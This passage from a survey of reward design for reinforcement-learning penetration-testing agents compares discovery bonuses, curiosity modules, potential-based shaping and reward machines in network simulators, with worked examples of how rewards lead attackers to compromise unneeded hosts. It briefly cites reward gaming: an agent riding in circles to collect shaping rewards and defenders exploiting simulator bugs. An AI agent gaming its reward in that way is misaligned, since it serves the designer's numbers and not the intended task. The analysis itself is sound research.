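Here V_d is the discovery bonus and n_dh is the number of hosts the scan found for the first time. All other actions keep the usual reward, value minus cost. The agent can discover each host only once, so the total bonus can't exceed V_d times the number of hosts. The bonus is part of the task's reward, unlike the novelty bonuses that some learning algorithms compute.

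In NASimJax, V_d is 1 and a target is worth 50. Simon and colleagues describe the V_d bonus as a mild incentive for exploration. They don't list V_d among StochNASim's settings, but it is probably also 1, because StochNASim builds on NASim's *Scenario Generator*, where the default is 1.

The next table shows how many new hosts a subnet scan must reveal for the whole effort to yield a positive net reward, if the agent's only gain is a bonus of 1 per new host.

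| What the agent must do | Loss before the bonus | New hosts needed for a profit |
|---|---|---|
| Scan from a host it already controls | 1.00 | 2 |
| Gain user access to a worthless host, then scan | 4.33 | 5 |
| Gain root on a worthless host, then scan | 7.67 | 8 |
| Gain root on a host worth 5, as in StochNASim, then scan | 2.67 | 3 |

The bonus mainly encourages an agent to scan from hosts it already controls. In NASimJax's networks of 40 hosts, a subnet has two or three hosts on average. At the middle training density, each subnet connects onwards to one or two others, so a scan would reveal about three new hosts, far fewer than the eight needed to justify gaining root on a worthless host.

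The last row of the table could matter more in StochNASim, where three new hosts are enough. But the largest networks there have eight hosts, and the host that reveals several others at once is the entry host, which the agent needs anyway. An extra host in a subnet the agent has already scanned earns no bonus, so taking it still loses 1.67.

In NASimJax, the chance of finding a target is a much stronger incentive than the bonus. Each host in the 40-host networks has a 15 per cent chance of being a target worth 50, so an unexplored host has an expected value of 7.5 from that chance alone. Gaining root on the host deducts slightly less than this from the reward, 6 if nothing fails. If the agent also scans the host's operating system, services and processes, the deduction rises to 9, and the host is no longer worth taking for its own sake. The agent may still have to take it, because the episode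 continues until it has taken every target.

*Mind the Gap*, whose agent attacks a single host, uses a much larger reward for information, equal to a tenth of the reward for breaking in. The agent starts with no knowledge of the host and has 100 steps to compromise it. It earns the information reward for learning details such as the operating system, the running services or the fingerprint of a website. With only one host, this rewards progress, since the agent needs to know what the host runs to choose the right exploit from a large set.

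On a network, the same ratio could change which hosts are worth taking. In the running example, the reward for discovering a host would be a tenth of the target's value, or 10. Gaining root on a worthless host and scanning from it subtracts 7.67 from the agent's reward, so discovering a single new host would more than offset the break-in, whether or not that host led to anything of value. The agent would therefore have a reason to keep exploring even after it knew where the target was.

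### What agents learned in StochNASim

Simon and colleagues used StochNASim to test how well agents search when they differ in what they can remember. The networks had five to eight hosts, two of them targets. An observation contains only the result of the latest action. If a scan shows that a service is absent, the observation looks the same as if the agent had never scanned for it. An agent without memory therefore can't tell which hosts it has already examined.

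All five agents used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves the policy directly and limits how much each update can change it. They differed only in how they handled past observations.

| Agent | What it has of the past | Training steps to converge | What its trained policy did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | nothing | 4 million | spread its choices almost evenly over all kinds of action |
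| Frame stacking | a fixed number of recent observations | 4 million | tried exploits in turn, but matched escalations to what it had found |
| Augmented observations | a running record of everything it has found | 1 million | scanned, then chose a matching attack |
| LSTM | a summary that the network learns to keep | 4 million | scanned, but needed almost twice as many steps |
| Transformer-XL | earlier observations that the network learns to consult | 2 million | tried every exploit in turn, then every escalation |

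The agent with the simple record learned fastest and earned the most reward. Simon and colleagues ran 250 trials per design to find good settings, then trained the best version of each five times. For the two more complex designs, settings such as memory length accounted for less than 15 per cent of the variation in performance, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain their weaker results.

Simon and colleagues ran the best agent of each type for 50 episodes on the same series of networks. They counted each agent's actions by type and examined one representative episode step by step. The agent with the running record wasted very few actions, while the Transformer-XL agent wasted many. Wasting actions doesn't necessarily increase spread, since an exploit that doesn't fit the host compromises nothing.

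The best agent's step count gives a rough estimate of how many hosts it compromised. If it ran all three configuration scans on each host, needed 1.11 attempts for each of the two attacks, and ran one subnet scan, it would take about six actions per host. Its 15 to 20 steps would then be enough for about three hosts. Given how the generator lays out networks, three also appears to be the fewest hosts an agent must compromise in a network of five to seven: the entry host, a target in the sensitive subnet and a target among the user hosts. An agent that ran fewer scans could have compromised one or two more, but it had little time to search the user hosts one by one.

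The agents probably didn't need to search, because they had learned where the target tends to be. Every design except the LSTM got its highest score on networks of seven hosts. Simon and colleagues explain that the seventh host always comes last in the user subnet, which makes it a reliable guess for the remaining target. An eighth host creates a further subnet, and every agent except plain PPO did worse there. StochNASim changes the software on each host in every episode, but its layout is regular enough that an agent can often skip the search. Its results may therefore understate how far an agent would spread on a network with no such pattern.

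Simon and colleagues also compared agents trained on four fixed networks with agents that met a new network in every episode. All of the agents kept the running record. Those trained on fixed networks averaged a reward of 195 on the four they knew but failed badly on 100 new ones. Those trained on changing networks averaged 167 on both familiar and new networks.

The difference of 28 is a rough estimate of how much return an agent gains by knowing a network in advance, though the four fixed networks may have been easier. It can't be converted into a number of unneeded hosts, because each one lowers the return by only 1.67 in StochNASim and most of the difference could have come from scans and wrong guesses.

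### Larger networks in NASimJax

NASimJax places its targets at random, which removes the pattern that made StochNASim's targets easy to guess. A network of 40 hosts has about six targets. If the agent could reach every host but could recognise a target only after entering it, the formula for k targets gives an average of about 35 hosts entered, including 29 ordinary hosts. In a network of 16 hosts with three targets, the average is about 13 hosts entered, including 10 ordinary ones. Real episodes would involve fewer hosts, since some subnets are cut off from the attacker. But an agent that solves these networks has probably compromised most of the hosts it could reach, even though it gets no reward for ordinary ones.

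The agents may have had some help with the other part of the search, finding out what each host runs. Simon and colleagues blocked attacks that didn't match a host's operating system and software, to save training time. If the blocking is based on the host's true configuration, the agent can't choose a wrong exploit and doesn't need configuration scans. The larger penalty for exploits, meant to discourage guessing, would then have few guesses to prevent.

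The main experiment tested whether agents could handle networks with more or fewer connections than those they had trained on. Simon and colleagues trained each agent at one of three densities, where density is the probability that two subnets are connected, and tested it at five. They compared four ways of choosing the training networks:

- Domain randomization draws a new random network for every episode.
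- Prioritized Level Replay, in two versions, returns to networks where the agent still falls well short of what seems possible.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes small changes to those networks.

With 16 hosts, neither the method nor the density made a meaningful difference. With 26 and 40 hosts, agents trained on the sparsest networks did best at every density, including densities higher than any they had trained on. Training on dense networks reduced performance most under domain randomization. With 26 hosts, those agents solved about 29 per cent of the test networks, or 19 per cent with an LSTM, while the other methods all stayed above 90 per cent with an LSTM. With 40 hosts, dense training also reduced performance under ACCEL, whose LSTM agents solved about 31 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the better version of Prioritized Level Replay.

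Simon and colleagues attribute the result to sparse networks leaving fewer hosts within reach, so that the agent practises on short attacks before it faces long ones. This is plausible because an untrained agent is unlikely to find six targets scattered among 40 hosts by chance. But we can't tell from the share of networks solved whether the better agents found the targets with fewer break-ins or kept breaking into hosts until they had taken them all.

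### Deciding when to stop

In NASimEmu, the agent has to end the episode itself, so after finding one target it must decide whether another is likely enough to justify continuing.

Each subnet has its own probability that a host in it is a target. If hosts are targets independently of one another and the agent knows these probabilities, failing to find a target on one host doesn't change the probability for the next. With the costs used above and a target worth 100, the agent should enter every host whose probability is above 3.4 per cent and stop when none is left. If a target is worth 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.3 per cent. A very large target reward can therefore make an agent search almost the whole network for targets that probably aren't there, even if it gets no reward for ordinary hosts.

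Janisch and colleagues included a scenario that tests whether an agent can decide when to stop. It contains no targets, so the best policy is to end the attack as soon as the agent recognises the scenario. Their agents couldn't do this because they had no memory. A subnet scan that finds nothing leaves NASimEmu's observation unchanged, so the agents couldn't tell that they had already looked. Janisch and colleagues left the stopping problem to later research and ended every episode after 20 steps. Their results show how much reward an agent could collect in that time, but they don't show whether it would have stopped sensibly.

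Within this limit, they compared a standard neural network, which treats each position in its list of hosts separately, with one that applies the same calculation to every host. The two did about equally well on the kinds of computer network they had trained on. On computer networks with a different layout and size, the one with the shared calculation did better, whether it had trained on small networks and moved to larger ones or the reverse. They measured average reward per step, so it's again unknown how many hosts without sensitive data the agents entered.

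One run on virtual machines provides a rare host-by-host record of a search. The network had ten machines, including the router and the attacker's own. The agent broke into the entry host, scanned from it and found four more hosts in two subnets. It chose one of these, exploited its file-transfer service and found nothing sensitive. It then moved to the other subnet, where a scan showed a host running MySQL. It broke into that host, found the sensitive file and escalated to root. In total, the agent took 17 steps and compromised three hosts.

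Breaking into the second of those hosts earned the agent no reward, though it may have been reasonable. Janisch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned from it which subnet was which, so that a single break-in ruled out several hosts at once. But they mention only the file-transfer service on that host. If the scan had already shown that MySQL was missing, the break-in would have been unnecessary, because the host couldn't have been a target and its subnet led nowhere further in this layout.

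## Curiosity bonuses

An agent can learn to search a network only if it sometimes finds a target. Under a target-only reward, every action before the first target lowers the return, so an untrained agent gets no sign that breaking into the entry host was progress. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing Based on Improved Deep Q-Network*, call this the sparse reward problem and note that it gets worse as networks grow. In one of their NASim scenarios, the agent chooses among 12 operations on each of 17 hosts, or 204 possible actions. If only one of these opens a way in, with probability 0.8, an agent acting at random needs about 255 attempts on average to get in, and then several more successful steps to earn any reward.

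A common remedy is an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the learning algorithm computes for novelty or surprise. The agent then maximises the sum of two rewards:

r_t = r_t^e + r_t^i

Here r_t^e is the extrinsic reward, which comes from the task, and r_t^i is the intrinsic reward. StochNASim's discovery bonus is the same in every episode, whereas an intrinsic reward shrinks as the agent gets used to what it finds. Unlike potential-based shaping, an intrinsic reward can change which policy is best while it lasts.

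### Prediction error as a reward

The best-known version is the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. It rewards the agent for outcomes it failed to predict, in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the states before and after an action into two lists of numbers, the features φ(s_t) and φ(s_{t+1}).
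2. An inverse model guesses from these two lists which action the agent took. Its errors also train the encoder.
3. A forward model takes φ(s_t) and the action a_t, and predicts the next features, φ̂(s_{t+1}).
4. The bonus is the squared error of that prediction, multiplied by a scaling factor η:

r_t^i = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

Throughout training, the module updates both models to minimise (1 − β)L_I + βL_F, where L_I is the inverse model's loss and L_F is the forward model's. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) set β to 0.2 in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*. They give this as the original recommendation, and it weights the inverse model's loss four times as heavily as the forward model's.

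The inverse model is meant to keep irrelevant surprises from raising the bonus. The encoder only needs to keep information that helps identify the agent's action, so it can drop changes unrelated to the agent. A successful exploit changes the features because it changes the agent's access to a host. The first few times an agent breaks into a given host, the forward model predicts the result badly and the agent earns a large bonus, whether or not the host helps it get further into the network.

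This bonus may never fade completely, because exploits sometimes fail at random. At best, the forward model can predict the average of success and failure. If success has probability p and moves the features by a distance d, the expected squared error per attempt is p(1 − p)d². A break-in takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected total error is (1 − p)d². A forward model that always predicted no change would have a total error of d², so a share of 1 − p remains however long training lasts. For the exploits in the running example, that share is 10 per cent.

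### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues published in 2019, avoids this problem by measuring how unfamiliar a state is, not how unpredictable. It uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and the predictor f̂ learns to reproduce its output on the states the agent visits. The bonus is the remaining difference:

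r_t^i = ‖f̂(s_{t+1}) − f(s_{t+1})‖²

The predictor does well on states it has seen often and badly on new ones. A failed exploit and a successful one lead to different states, and both become familiar after enough visits, so the bonus can fade even when the outcome remains random.

RND rewards unfamiliar states, and a network has many more states than hosts. In the running example, the agent can have no access, user access or root on each of the three A hosts, which gives 27 combinations. An agent that has often taken A1 and A2 separately may still get a bonus for holding both at once. The size of the bonus depends on how well the predictor generalises from the combinations it was trained on.

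### Whether the trained agent keeps the habit

The bonus ends when training does, but the policy still reflects what earned reward at that point. Suppose ordinary hosts in the running example are worth 0 and the agent already has root on D and A1. Taking A2 earns a total intrinsic bonus of 20 at first, which halves every 1,000 times the agent takes it. Without discounting, taking A2 still reduces the return by 6.67.

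| Times the agent has taken A2 | Bonus | Net effect of taking A2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | +13.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | +3.3 |
| 2,000 | 5 | −1.7 |
| 4,000 | 1.25 | −5.4 |

The detour stops being worthwhile after about 1,585 visits. An agent whose training ends before then will keep taking A2, although the task never rewarded it. Longer training may not remove the habit quickly either, because the bonus falls mainly when the agent visits A2, and near the break-even point visiting A2 barely changes the return. A designer could avoid this by switching the bonus off for the last part of training, while the agent still tries alternatives and can learn that A2 lowers its return by 6.67.

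If the agent adds the two rewards without weighting them, as Zhou and colleagues' agent does, the bonus must exceed the same thresholds as a host's value: 6.7 without discounting, 8.8 with a discount factor of 0.99, and 2.2 with that discount factor and no action costs. Bates and colleagues weighted the task reward by 0.9 and the bonus by 0.1, which would raise the undiscounted threshold from 6.7 to 60. They also set η to 0.01, so the squared prediction error would have to exceed 12,000 before A2 was worth taking. Curiosity would therefore probably not influence which hosts the agent attacks.

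If the simulator generates a new network for every episode, the bonus may level off well above zero. If it never falls below 8, then without discounting the agent gains 1.33 in every episode by taking A2, however long it trains. It will then keep taking such hosts in networks where it earns no bonus for them.

It is hard to predict how high an ICM bonus would stay in StochNASim, because that depends on what the encoder keeps. The forward model can't predict which operating system a scan of a new host will reveal. But the inverse model can identify the scan just from the fact that a result came back, so the encoder may discard the operating system. If the encoder keeps it, an agent without memory could keep earning the bonus by alternating between scans of the same two hosts, because its latest observation never contains the result that the next scan will repeat. These scans would waste actions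 without compromising anything. A running record of past results would remove the loophole.

Curiosity could also reduce spread by helping the agent reach the target earlier, which would leave more of training for comparing routes and dropping unnecessary steps. The net effect has to be measured, and the published experiments were not designed to do that.

### Curious attackers in NASim

Zhou and colleagues added five techniques to a deep Q-network, including the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM). The other four add noise to the network's weights to vary the agent's choices, favour policies that keep several options open, replay informative experiences more often, and estimate the value of a state separately from the value of each action. A second version of the agent also chose the host and the operation separately, which reduced the network's outputs in the 17-host scenario from 204 to 29.

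Ordinary hosts were worth 0, each target 100 and a honeypot −100. An episode ended when the agent had root on every target, attacked the honeypot or ran out of steps. The version with separate choices learned a near-optimal attack in about 600 episodes, and the version without them took about 1,000. A plain deep Q-network never learned one. On generated networks of 80, 120 and 150 hosts, each with two targets, the version with separate choices needed about 200, 300 and 400 episodes respectively. The version without them struggled on the networks of 120 and 150 hosts.

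Both versions included curiosity, so the difference between them shows the effect of separating the choices. The plain network lacked all five techniques, so its failure can't be attributed to the lack of curiosity alone. The reward was target-only apart from the honeypot, so any incentive to take surplus hosts would have come from the bonus. Zhou and colleagues report reward and steps per episode. Steps fell during training as reward rose, so the agents did not keep exploring just for novelty. However, a few surplus hosts would be hard to see in these averages.

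Ren, Liu and colleagues combined ICM with a recurrent agent in *Automated Penetration Testing Based on LSTM and Advanced Curiosity Exploration* (2024). Simon and colleagues report that the agent used PPO with an LSTM to handle partial observability, and the curiosity module to help it explore. They criticise this and similar studies for typically testing on fixed networks, comparing against few alternatives and tuning the agents too little to show where an improvement came from. On a fixed network, most of the bonus should fade with enough training, so such tests would miss any lasting effect of curiosity on spread.

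In 2025, one group applied the same five techniques as Zhou and colleagues, including the curiosity module, to the computer networks of power systems. But curiosity isn't always necessary. All five of Simon and colleagues' designs in StochNASim learned to reach both targets without it, although those networks were small and their reward was less sparse.

### CLAP

In *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing*, Yang and Liu present CLAP, an agent that uses a curiosity bonus, random network distillation (RND), to help it find rewards at all. Its other two main parts are a coverage mechanism, which discourages it from repeating actions, and a multi-objective critic, which produces attackers with different priorities.

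The agent learns with PPO. It makes separate estimates of how much better than expected an action was for the task reward and for the RND bonus, then updates its policy with their sum. Yang and Liu do not state how they weighted the two.

The coverage mechanism counts how often the agent has taken each action in the current episode. A small neural network decides, from the current observation, how strongly these counts should influence the next choice. An additional loss penalises the agent for putting a high probability on actions it has already used:

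L = Σ min(a_i, c_i)

Here a_i is the probability the agent gives to action i and c_i is the count for that action. Yang and Liu compare this to a human tester who concentrates on newly discovered parts of a network. The loss should reduce wasted actions, but it doesn't protect surplus hosts from attack. In the running example, an agent with root on A1 has never attacked A2 or T, so the loss treats both attacks as equally new. The loss could even push the agent towards a surplus host by discouraging it from retrying a failed exploit on a host it needs.

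Yang and Liu tested CLAP in NASim on networks of 8, 16 and 23 hosts. They compared it with a plain deep Q-network, Zhou and colleagues' agent and a hierarchical deep Q-network, which divides the large set of actions among several smaller agents. All of them learned the best policy on the smallest network. With 16 hosts, the plain deep Q-network failed and Zhou's agent became unstable. CLAP learned more slowly than the Q-learning methods but was more stable, especially on larger networks. The comparison didn't include a version of CLAP without RND, so it doesn't isolate the effect of curiosity.

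For the second set of tests, Yang and Liu adapted the first CAGE challenge so that CLAP played the attacker. Each action became available only once its preconditions held, and the number of choices grew as the agent advanced. The agent earned a large reward for compromising the target host. Actions carried no penalty, so only discounting discouraged detours, and a small curiosity bonus could have made it worthwhile to compromise hosts the attack didn't need. CLAP still learned shorter attacks than the hierarchical network, which converged early to a worse solution. This suggests that curiosity left few unnecessary steps in CLAP's attacks, though again the measure was the number of actions.

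The third experiment concerns spread most directly. Yang and Liu gave the agent two rewards, one for compromising target hosts with few actions and another for each host on which it escalated its privileges. They describe this as the choice between depth and breadth in penetration testing. The usual way to combine two such rewards is a weighted sum. CLAP instead uses the weighted Chebyshev distance from an ideal point:

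V = max w_o |V_o − Z_o|, taken over all objectives o

V_o is the expected return for objective o, w_o is its weight, and Z_o is slightly better than the best value found so far. Applied to the running example, with 10 for every host on which the agent gains root and the small offset in Z_o left out, the two methods compare as follows:

| Hosts taken | Target return | Foothold return | Weighted sum (0.6 and 0.4) | Chebyshev distance (0.6 and 0.4) |
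|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80.0 | 30 | 60 | 8 |
| 4 | 73.3 | 40 | 60 | 4 |
| 5 | 66.7 | 50 | 60 | 8 |

With a weighted sum, the agent should take three hosts if the weight on the target is above 0.6 and five if it is below, so it never has a reason to prefer exactly four. With Chebyshev distance, where smaller is better, the four-host attack is best for any target weight between about 0.43 and 0.75. PPO treats a larger value as better, and Yang and Liu do not explain how CLAP reconciles the two.

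The study trained agents with a range of weights and kept the best. For each of these, it plotted the number of actions needed to compromise the target against the number of hosts on which the agent had gained privileged access. The Chebyshev agents did better than the weighted-sum agents on the two measures taken together. The host count roughly measures how widely an agent spread, but it doesn't separate the hosts the agent needed from the rest. The agents that spread most widely took extra hosts because the second reward was given per host, not because of curiosity.

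A diverse set of attackers may also reach more of a network than any one of them does, just as a single agent reaches more of it over repeated tests by varying its route.

An expanded version of *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing* appeared in 2025, with "coverage-based" replacing "curiosity-driven" in its title. Its abstract reports tests on networks of up to 500 hosts and nearly 35 per cent fewer attack operations than earlier methods. It describes the coverage mechanism as handling the growing number of actions and does not mention curiosity.

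### Curious defenders in the CAGE challenges

The most striking results for curiosity in network security come from defending agents. Bates and colleagues report that the winning entry in the first CAGE challenge used it, and that it improved one PPO defender's score "by nearly double" against B-line, a scripted attacker that knows the network's layout and heads almost straight for its goal. In a related entry, which came third in the second challenge, curiosity again helped against B-line, but not against Meander, a scripted attacker that explores each subnet thoroughly before moving on.

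Bates and colleagues then tested curiosity themselves on a corrected version of the second challenge. They trained 15 copies of the challenge's winning defender with ICM and 15 without it against each attacker. The table gives the average score over 100 steps, where 0 is the best possible, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Attacker | Without curiosity | With curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | −16.0 (5.5) | −18.1 (10.0) |
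| Meander | −17.0 (4.3) | −19.0 (7.8) |

Curiosity made the defender slightly worse and less consistent. Raising η from 0.01 to 1 in a smaller test did not help either. Bates and colleagues suggest the winning defender had already learned everything it could, partly because a fixed rule chose its decoys. They also suspect some of the earlier gains came from unusual strategies that exploited bugs in the simulator.

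None of these results apply to how an attacker spreads. A defender doesn't compromise hosts, and its rewards are penalties for what the attacker achieves. States unfamiliar to the defender may even be those in which the attacker has got further than usual, so a curiosity bonus could work against the defender's task. When an attacker breaks into a new host, it both makes progress and reaches an unfamiliar state, so the bonus is more likely to help it learn but also more likely to reward break-ins it doesn't need.

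## Intermediate rewards and potential-based shaping

A curiosity bonus can lead an agent to break into hosts that the task never rewarded. A designer can instead reward the agent for measurable progress towards the target. Adding such intermediate rewards is called reward shaping, and it can also misdirect the agent. In one case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned small rewards for moving towards its goal, and it learned to ride in circles to keep collecting them. In standard NASim, each host gives its reward only once, so an attacker can't collect rewards in a loop, but it can make detours to collect rewards from hosts it doesn't need.

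Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that gives an agent no reason to do either.

### The theorem and its proof

The designer first chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. The number can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

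F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards over an episode. Discounted to the start, the first three are:

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first and the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If G is the original return of an episode of T steps, the shaped return is

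G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential of every final state to 0, the middle term disappears. If the task never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards 0, and the term vanishes as long as the potential is bounded. Either way, G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence the starting state, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

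Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates in full. If a shaping reward can't be written as a difference of potentials, then in some task every policy that is optimal for the shaped reward is suboptimal for the original one. Such a reward can still be harmless in a particular task. In the running example, a bonus of 5 for each ordinary host is not a difference of potentials, but it doesn't change which policy is best because it is below the threshold of 6.67.

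### A flat bonus and a potential compared

Suppose a designer wants to encourage an agent in the running example to make progress, and considers two ways of doing so. One is a flat bonus of 20 for root on any host. The other is a potential based on distance to the target:

Φ(s) = −20 × (the number of hosts on which the agent still needs root to finish)

The agent needs three hosts at the start, so the potential begins at −60. It rises to −40 with root on D, to −20 with root on any A host, and to 0 with root on T. Without discounting, each step earns the agent 20, the same as under the flat bonus. The schemes differ only when the agent holds A1 and then takes A2. The flat bonus gives it another 20, while the potential gives it nothing because it is no closer to T.

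| Hosts taken | Return without shaping | Return with the flat bonus | Return with the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, A1, T | 80.0 | 140.0 | 140.0 |
| D, A1, A2, T | 73.3 | 153.3 | 133.3 |
| all five | 66.7 | 166.7 | 126.7 |

The agent should take all five hosts with the flat bonus but only three with the potential. With the potential, each additional host lowers the return by 6.67, the same amount as without shaping.

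The potential also works better than a flat bonus when a defender can take hosts back. If the agent loses its only A host, the potential falls and the agent loses 20 in reward, which it regains by breaking in again. A flat bonus for every break-in would reward the agent for taking the same host repeatedly.

With discounting, the agent can get a small positive reward for wasting time. At γ = 0.99, an action that makes no progress while the potential is −20 earns 0.99 × (−20) + 20 = 0.2. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can generate shaping reward. However, the agent can't raise its total by looping. Two wasted actions earn 0.2 + 0.198 = 0.398, but they also delay the final 20 by two steps, which reduces its discounted value by 0.398.

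The small rewards that Gangupantulu and colleagues gave their agent for approaching the target may have favoured a longer path. If those rewards had been differences in a potential function, the agent would have collected the same total from them on either path.

### Limits of the guarantee

Potential-based shaping can't correct a per-host reward that is too high because, by the theorem, it doesn't change which attack is best, even when that attack takes surplus hosts. With each ordinary host worth 10, the best attack in the running example takes all five hosts. The potential adds the same 60 to every completed attack, so the agent should still take all five.

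The guarantee also requires the potential to be 0 in every terminal state (*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Suppose a designer uses a potential of 20 for each host the agent holds. An agent that takes D, A1, A2 and A3 collects 80. If the potential drops to 0 when the agent gets root on T and the episode ends, the agent loses that 80 and is left with the original return of 66.7. If the designer forgets to reset the potential, the agent keeps 20 for every host, including T. This is the flat bonus from the table, so the agent should take all five hosts.

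The same care is necessary when an agent can end the episode at will, as in NASimEmu. Suppose T is worth only 10, so that the shortest attack has an expected return of −10 and the agent does best to stop at once. With the distance potential, the designer should set the potential to 0 when the agent stops. Stopping then raises the potential from −60 to 0 and earns 60, while attacking earns 50, so stopping is still better by 10. If the designer leaves the potential at −60, stopping earns nothing and attacking still earns 50. The agent then does best to break into three hosts, even though the attack has an expected return of −10 without shaping.

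*PhysEDA* (2026), which applies shaping to circuit design, shows where the leftover term comes from in practice. Every episode starts from an empty board, so the starting potential is constant, but the final potential depends on the finished layout. The leftover term can therefore favour one layout over another unless the designer removes it.

The theorem is also limited to optimal policies, and a trained agent may be far from optimal. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount and steer exploration away from the useful parts of a task.

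The unlucky Q-learning agent described near the beginning shows how much the choice of potential matters. Having reached T only through A1 and A2, it valued an attack on A2 at about 87 and left the better, untried attack on T at its initial estimate of 0. Two potentials that preserve the same optimal policy would have opposite effects on it:

- If the potential of each state is the best return still available from it, then the potential with root on D and A1 is 93.3. The estimate for attacking A2 falls towards 86.7 − 93.3, or about −6.7. The untried attack on T starts at 0, which is now higher, so the agent tries it without waiting for a random choice.
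- With the distance potential of −20, the estimate for attacking A2 rises to about 106.7, while the attack on T still starts at 0. The agent is at least as stuck as before.

The difference arises because shaping is closely related to choosing the initial estimates in Q-learning. A high potential makes the agent treat untried actions as promising, and a low one makes it treat them as poor. But to set the ideal potential in the first case, the designer must already know the solution, which leaves little need to train an agent.

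Researchers have tried to extend the guarantee of potential-based shaping to other kinds of reward, with mixed success. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Harutyunyan and colleagues devised a way in 2015 to convert any reward into a potential that depends on the state, the action and the time. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy. They proposed shrinking the shaping reward to zero by the end of training.

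### Distance to a target the agent cannot see

A distance-based potential requires the target's location, which the training program has in a simulator even when the agent doesn't. In StochNASim, the program would have to recalculate the distances for each new network, but the starting potential would still not depend on the agent's actions.

The shaping terms cancel in the telescoping sum regardless of what the agent can observe, so a potential calculated from the hidden state should leave a partly blind agent's best strategy unchanged. Suppose again that only one of A1, A2 and A3 leads to T and that the agent has to gain root to find out which. Root on the right host earns a shaping reward of 20, and root on a wrong one earns nothing. Every completed attack still earns 60 in total. The best strategy therefore still compromises one useless host on average, and shaping can't eliminate the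 hosts compromised during the search.

One exception is algorithms that give the agent its latest reward as part of its observation. The agent could then use the shaping reward to tell whether it was on the right track, which it couldn't learn from the network itself. An agent trained this way might depend on that information, which would be missing in a real test.

Without a simulator that provides the solution, the designer has to base the potential on what the agent has discovered. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the theorem to potentials that depend on the whole history of states. A potential could then rise when the agent discovers a new subnet, for example, as long as it returned to 0 at the end of the episode. Such a potential might not be useful, since a new subnet may not bring the agent closer to its goal.

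### Reward machines

A reward machine breaks a task into subtasks and can give a different reward in each one. It is a state machine that runs alongside the environment and tracks which subtask the agent is on. Its definition is the tuple ⟨P, L, U, u₀, δᵘ, δʳ⟩, where P is a set of events, L detects which of them have just happened, U is the set of its states, and u₀ is the state it starts in. The function δᵘ gives the next state after an event, and δʳ gives the reward function.

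Li, Dai and Yan (2024), in *Knowledge-Informed Auto-Penetration Testing Based on Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machine*, used two reward machines to train attackers in CyberBattleSim. The simpler one works as follows:

1. The agent looks for login credentials.
2. Once it has found some, it tries to connect to a new node with them. If it runs out of unused credentials, it goes back to looking.
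3. Once connected, it tries to raise its privileges on the node. Success earns 1.
4. If this achieves the goal of the attack, the agent earns 10 and the machine stops. Otherwise it returns to one of the earlier subtasks.

The other machine adds a subtask at the start, in which the agent has to discover new nodes. Simon and colleagues describe the machines as a source of intermediate rewards for moving between predefined states, but both machines reward only the privilege escalation at the end of each round.

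Li and colleagues tested the machines on two standard networks: a chain with one valuable node, or flag, at the end, and a mesh with two flags to capture. They compared an agent that trains a separate neural network for each subtask with an ordinary deep Q-network that receives the same rewards but no information about which subtask it is on. Each agent trained for 100 episodes and then attacked 50 times.

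| Agent | Subtasks in the machine | Mean steps, chain | Median steps, mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network per subtask | 3 | 23.5 | 206 |
| One network per subtask | 4 | 21.3 | 211 |
| Single network | 3 | 29.8 | 336 |
| Single network | 4 | 767.5 | 305 |

The agents that kept track of their subtask reached the goal in fewer steps on both networks. Both kinds of agent received rewards of the same size, so the advantage came from the structure of the task. Li and colleagues also conclude that the more detailed machine is better, but the medians on the mesh slightly favour the simpler one.

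None of these figures measure how many hosts the agent takes beyond those it needs to reach the flag. On the chain, it needs every node. On the mesh, it could take unnecessary nodes, and the reward encourages it to. The machine repeats the same subtasks, and each new node on which the agent raises its privileges earns another reward of 1, whether or not the node leads to a flag. Actions carry no penalty. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward of 10 counts for less than 1 when it is 22 steps away. Attacks on the mesh typically took more than 200 steps, so for most of an attack the next node within reach would be worth more to the agent than a distant flag.

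Li and colleagues may not have seen this as a problem, because they state the goal of lateral movement as taking ownership of as many nodes as possible. However, they also describe the agent's task as capturing flags in few actions, and the reward fits the first aim better.

A reward machine without such a loop would treat surplus hosts differently. In the running example, a designer could list the subtasks as root on D, root on any A host, and root on T, with a reward of 20 for each. Once the agent has A1, the next subtask is root on T, so taking A2 completes nothing. Without discounting, these rewards equal those from the distance potential.

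This version is safe only if the list of subtasks is right. If the designer adds root on A3 as a subtask, the agent gains 13.3 by taking A3 as well as A1, although the attack needs only one of them. Rewarding the subtasks through a potential would prevent this mistake from changing the optimal policy. Ng and colleagues showed how to build potentials from subgoals, and *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping* extends this to subgoals in a fixed order.

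### Sparse and dense rewards for defenders

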